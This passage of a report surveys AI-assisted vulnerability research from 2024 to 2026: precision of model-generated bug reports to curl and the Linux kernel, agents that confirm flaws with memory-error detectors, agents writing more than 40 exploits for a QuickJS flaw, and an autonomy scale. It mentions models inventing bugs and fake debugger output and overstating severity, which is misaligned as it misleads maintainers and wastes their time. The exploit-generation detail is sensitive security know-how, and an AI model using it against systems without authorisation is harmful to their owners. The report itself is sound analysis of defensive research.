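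A related objection is that people mostly publish their successes. Rogers says choosing curl was a "calculated decision", given Stenberg's well-known complaints about AI reports, and a scan that found nothing would have attracted far less attention. He did publish some failures. Every scanner missed an infinite loop he had found by hand in image-size, a popular package for measuring images, even after he wrote a rule describing that kind of bug. But he doesn't give the number of correct and false reports for each of the around 20 well-known projects he scanned.

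The opposing view is that checking a lead takes less time than finding the bug unaided, so a model can save work even if most of its reports are wrong. The average checking time per real bug is the time needed to check one report divided by the share of reports that are real. For Li and colleagues, 150 hours of checking yielded 22 real vulnerabilities, or about seven hours each, even though 94% of the reports were false. That could be time well spent on software as important as the Linux kernel, though the maintainers may not agree that all 22 are real.

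The first curl list took even less time. Stenberg and his colleague Stefan Eissing got through it in a couple of days. If that means two eight-hour days each, they spent about 40 minutes per fix, but mostly on minor bugs. The bounty reports took far longer, at 30 to 240 person-hours per vulnerability, and the people who sent them did not have to put in those hours.

To settle the argument, researchers would need to publish the hours they spent, the number of reports they read and the targets where they found nothing. The accounts so far give only some of this:

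| Account | Hours spent checking | Reports read | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heelan on ksmbd | Not given | Given for the smaller test only | Runs that missed the known bug |
| Stenberg on the bounty | Rough range per report | Approximate weekly rate | Share of reports that were not vulnerabilities |
| Rogers and Stenberg on the scans | "A couple of days" for the first list | More than 400 received, not all read | A few examples |
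| ZeroPath on curl | Not given | Not given | None |
| Li and colleagues | More than 150 | 385 | Results for every project |

None of them measured how long an expert would need to find the same bugs without a model. Rogers comes closest with Squid. He reported about 50 issues after a manual audit, and some years later the scanner found more than 200 bugs. But he doesn't say how long the audit or the scan took, and the second count includes ordinary bugs. Squid's maintainers were short of time and money and took two and a half years to get through his first 50 issues.

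## 2026: models that test their own findings

In most of the discoveries from 2024 and 2025, including Heelan's with o3, the model only read code, and a person had to check its reports. By 2026 researchers often ran models as agents, which can take actions, see the results and decide what to do next. An agent can build a program, run it and try to trigger a suspected flaw. If it can't trigger the flaw, it can drop the report before anyone spends time on it.

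### How an automatic check works

To test a suspected use-after-free in a C program, an agent can first build the program with a memory-error detector, such as AddressSanitizer for ordinary programs or KASAN for the Linux kernel. The detector tracks which memory the program may use and checks most reads and writes against that record. When the program frees a block, the detector marks it off limits and delays its reuse. If the program then accesses the block through an old pointer, the detector reports where the program freed the memory and where it used it again.

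The agent writes an input meant to set off the detector and runs the program. If the detector doesn't go off, the agent can reread the code, change the input and try again. The harness forwards a report only if it includes an input that sets off the detector.

Such testing removes many false positives. A model may report a use-after-free that cannot occur because of a safeguard it overlooked, in which case no input will set off the alarm. A report about a function that does not exist also fails. But the harness has to run the test and record the output itself, because a model can invent test output as easily as it can invent a bug. The fake debugger session that curl received in 2025, for example, looked like the result of a test.

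### What the check cannot judge

A test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that the code is safe. Some flaws appear only when two threads reach certain instructions at almost the same moment, and an agent may give up before that happens. Stricter checking lowers the number of false positives, but it may also throw out real flaws like these.

A memory-error detector also misses flaws that don't involve memory misuse. One flaw that Vulnhuntr found in Langflow let a user reach other people's data by changing an identifier. A program with such a flaw runs normally but returns the wrong person's record. An agent can test for this with two accounts, but the test requires knowing which data each user is allowed to see.

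An alarm proves that a bug exists, but an attacker may not be able to gain anything from it. The test may require administrator rights or use the program in a way that nobody would in practice. Someone still has to decide whether the bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is.

### Heelan's QuickJS experiment

An exploit, a working attack that uses a flaw, is easier to check because it either achieves its goal or doesn't. Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, describes an experiment that relies on this. An agent he had built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had found a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. He then asked agents running Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to write exploits for the flaw in six scenarios with different protections, restrictions and goals.

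The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. All the exploits used the same flaw, so they count as one vulnerability.

Heelan could check whether the exploits worked without reading them. In some scenarios the goal was to start a shell, a program that carries out typed commands. The harness listened for network connections on the same machine, ran QuickJS with the exploit, and sent it a command to run another program that would connect back. QuickJS could not normally start programs or open connections, so a connection showed that the exploit had started a shell.

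Heelan argues that a task can be automated on a large scale if an agent can search for solutions by itself and check them quickly and accurately without human help. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* makes a similar point and adds that an agent never gets bored.

Most scenarios took less than an hour. Heelan allowed 30 million tokens per run, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. On the hardest task, GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens and took just over three hours. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents running in parallel.

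The experiment is weak evidence of how well the agents find flaws, since Heelan gave them one. In his post, he doesn't say how many wrong reports his discovery agent produced before it found the QuickJS flaw. QuickJS is far smaller and simpler than the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox, and the exploits relied on known gaps in the protections.

### An intern's find in the Linux kernel

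In *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), an intern at STAR Labs, a security firm in Singapore, describes finding a flaw in net/sched, the part of the Linux kernel that decides when and in what order to send network packets. According to Mascellino's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (2026), the intern was Lee Jia Jie, who had not worked on the kernel before.

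The flaw, CVE-2026-53264, is a use-after-free that depends on timing, like the logoff bug that o3 found in ksmbd. One thread looks up a shared object while another frees it without waiting for threads that may still be reading it. The flaw had been in the kernel for two or three years. The kernel's developers fixed it by delaying the release of the memory.

Lee chose to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, and tailored his attack to a CentOS desktop for the TyphoonPwn hacking contest. He doesn't say whether he or the model picked net/sched, but he writes that AI found the bug "without much extra context". He also used AI to write a proof of concept that set off KASAN and to make the flaw easier to trigger. AI sped up his work, but he found that it had blind spots and sometimes reasoned poorly, so he still had to use his own judgement.

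The evidence for Lee's find is stronger than for Heelan's find of May 2025, which had no proof of concept. Lee had the KASAN alarm, and his finished exploit worked in all ten attempts on his own laptop. The developers' patch is further confirmation.

Lee's first proof confirmed the bug, but it used operations that only an administrator could perform, so he had to find an attack route open to ordinary users. At first, triggering the flaw could take more than 15 minutes, so an automatic check with a ten-minute limit might have rejected a real vulnerability. Lee eventually cut the time to about five seconds.

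Lee never demonstrated the exploit at the contest, because three others won before his turn. He then learned that KyleBot, an AI system, had reported the same bug two days before the contest. He wasn't surprised, because the AI had needed so little help to find it. The title of his post refers to n-days, which are flaws that are already public, and he wrote that with AI even new bugs felt like n-days.

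Lee also reported two exploitable flaws in the kernel's performance-monitoring code, including CVE-2026-64300. He was not targeting that code and found both while trying out other tools. One turned up in a search for the same coding mistake as in net/sched. He does not name the model he used or say how many wrong leads it produced, so the model's precision is unknown.

### What a laboratory can spend

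On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run of an automated system on the Linux kernel. Agents looked for flaws, confirmed them, judged whether an attacker could use them and wrote patches. They found 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, and the run cost $1.2 million. According to Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, the agents used an unreleased model to build working exploits for all of them, at about $1,280 per flaw.

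An individual could afford $1,280 but could not count on finding a flaw for that amount, because it is an average over a very large search. The whole search cost as much as about 40,000 of Heelan's $30 runs. Heelan wrote that his budget, rather than the models, eventually limited what he could do. Independent researchers also had no access to OpenAI's model.

### curl: real bugs, wrong labels

In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports to curl had been practically gone since the spring. The project had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all involving AI to some extent. Many included good proofs of concept, which used to be hard to write but now took "a prompt or two".

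ISRG, the non-profit behind the Let's Encrypt certificate service, describes a similar change across open-source software. In its account, a language model's report in 2025 was quite likely to be worthless, while one from 2026 probably points to a real bug but may misjudge its severity. Automatic checks are a plausible cause, but curl had also ended its bounty, which removed the reward for sending junk, and the models had improved. Stenberg's account doesn't separate these effects.

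The most detailed figures come from a scan that curl asked for. Anthropic runs a free service, OSS-Scanner, that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source projects, and a curl maintainer signed the project up in late October. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

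| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as correct, and 91% if ordinary bugs count too. The scanner was good at finding mistakes in the code but poor at identifying which ones were vulnerabilities. The completely wrong report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

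The 11% was below curl's average for 2026. The 80% was far above the usual share of ordinary bugs, about 43% earlier in the year. However, the maintainers had recently raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities under the old standard. Anthropic's email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined.

The reports were better but created no less work. Forty-one of the 45 described something to fix, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg called the findings trivial and said curl might reconsider taking part if they remained so.

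### Duplicates, inflated severity and a new rule

In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that each report took hours to days to deal with, and that better reports took longer. Some were duplicates, because several people were running the same tools. He also quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security products, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reading them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan.

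Reporters also tend to exaggerate. The scanner rated one of its 45 findings as medium severity, and the curl project lowered it to low. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, writes that it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem. Models often found odd combinations of curl's options that did something unexpected. Many of these combinations would never occur in real use, or would go wrong every time, so any programmer using them would notice at once. A proof of concept can work in such a case even though there is no real danger.

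From 26 October 2026, curl required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, while high and critical ones stayed private until there was a fix. More than 90% of submissions over the previous few years had been below high severity. The maintainers were overloaded and hoped that outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes. Stenberg admitted that attackers would get slightly more time to use the minor flaws.

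If curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real but minor vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation can assign one. A rising CVE count may therefore include many flaws that the maintainers consider unimportant.

### A scale for autonomy

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a November 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, places many of these results on a scale of how much of a task a system can do without a person. It rates finding flaws, confirming them, patching them and checking patches separately.

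| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| A0 | Nothing useful |
| A1 | Advise a person who does all the work |
| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plan and run the whole task, though a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work on many of them over long periods |

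Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower the level. A separate rating, from C0 to C3, covers precision. C0 means that most results are wrong, in which case the level doesn't count. C1 means that most are right. C2 means that they are right about as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time if no expert rate is known. C3 means that they meet the C2 standard on code that experts have examined for years.

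By this measure, systems moved from A2 in early 2024 to A4 in mid-2025 for finding and confirming flaws. By November 2026 they had reached A4 with C2 precision, even with models that anyone can download. AI agents did most of the reading and scoring for the survey, and two of the researchers reviewed every rating. In a first comparison on 16 recent ratings, the researchers and the agents agreed on the level for 10. After the researchers clarified the rules and the agents rescored everything, they agreed on 15.

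The precision figures behind the ratings are high. By June 2025 the bounty programmes on HackerOne had judged 72% of one system's 886 closed reports to be genuine, and in May 2026 a security firm confirmed 96% of another system's findings. A system for Android apps reached 97% in August 2025, though the system itself confirmed the zero-days it reported. Such figures depend heavily on the targets and on who filtered the reports first. For example, the vendor's staff had already reviewed the reports behind the 72%. The survey also cites a 94% confirmation rate for RepoAudit, but Li and colleagues found 65 of 67 RepoAudit reports to be false. The Anthropic scan of curl would rate only C0, because the survey counts a find as correct only if it is a real vulnerability.

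Lbath and colleagues rate Vulnhuntr at A3 and C1. Protect AI never published an error rate, so the C1 presumably rests on other evidence, such as accepted fixes. They do not rate Heelan's work or Lee's. By their definitions, o3's search of ksmbd would probably be A2, because Heelan chose the code, the type of bug and the procedure. Its 22% precision in the smaller test would make it C0, so the A2 rating would not count. Lee's search looks like A3, with unknown precision. The QuickJS agents would reach A4 for confirming a flaw, because they wrote working exploits without help.

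Human filtering may also affect whether maintainers fix the bugs. By November 2026, they had fixed 5% of the 3,216 reports that Anthropic had sent them directly, and 25% of the 1,871 that a security firm had reviewed first. The two groups of reports also differed in their targets, severity and age, so the review may not explain the whole difference.

### Counting AI finders

Lbath and colleagues also counted the CVE records that name an AI system or its operator as the finder. They found 268 in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. The whole catalogue gained 89,749 records in those ten months, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025, so the 2,290 made up only about 2.6% of the new records.

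AI's true share of the discoveries is probably much higher than 2.6%, because only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder and most do not mention the tools used. Every recent report to curl involved AI, but a record that credits only the person who sent the report would not count toward that figure. A credit to AI also doesn't show how much of the work the model did.

First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had previously fallen every year since 2022. The number of distinct finders rose from 3,987 to 10,326. The researchers suggest that AI has opened the field to people without a track record, and Lee's internship fits that explanation. But each credited name counts as a finder, and as a new one if no earlier record since 2018 credits it, so the newcomers could include experienced researchers using new names and newly credited AI systems.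 The records don't show how many newcomers used a model.
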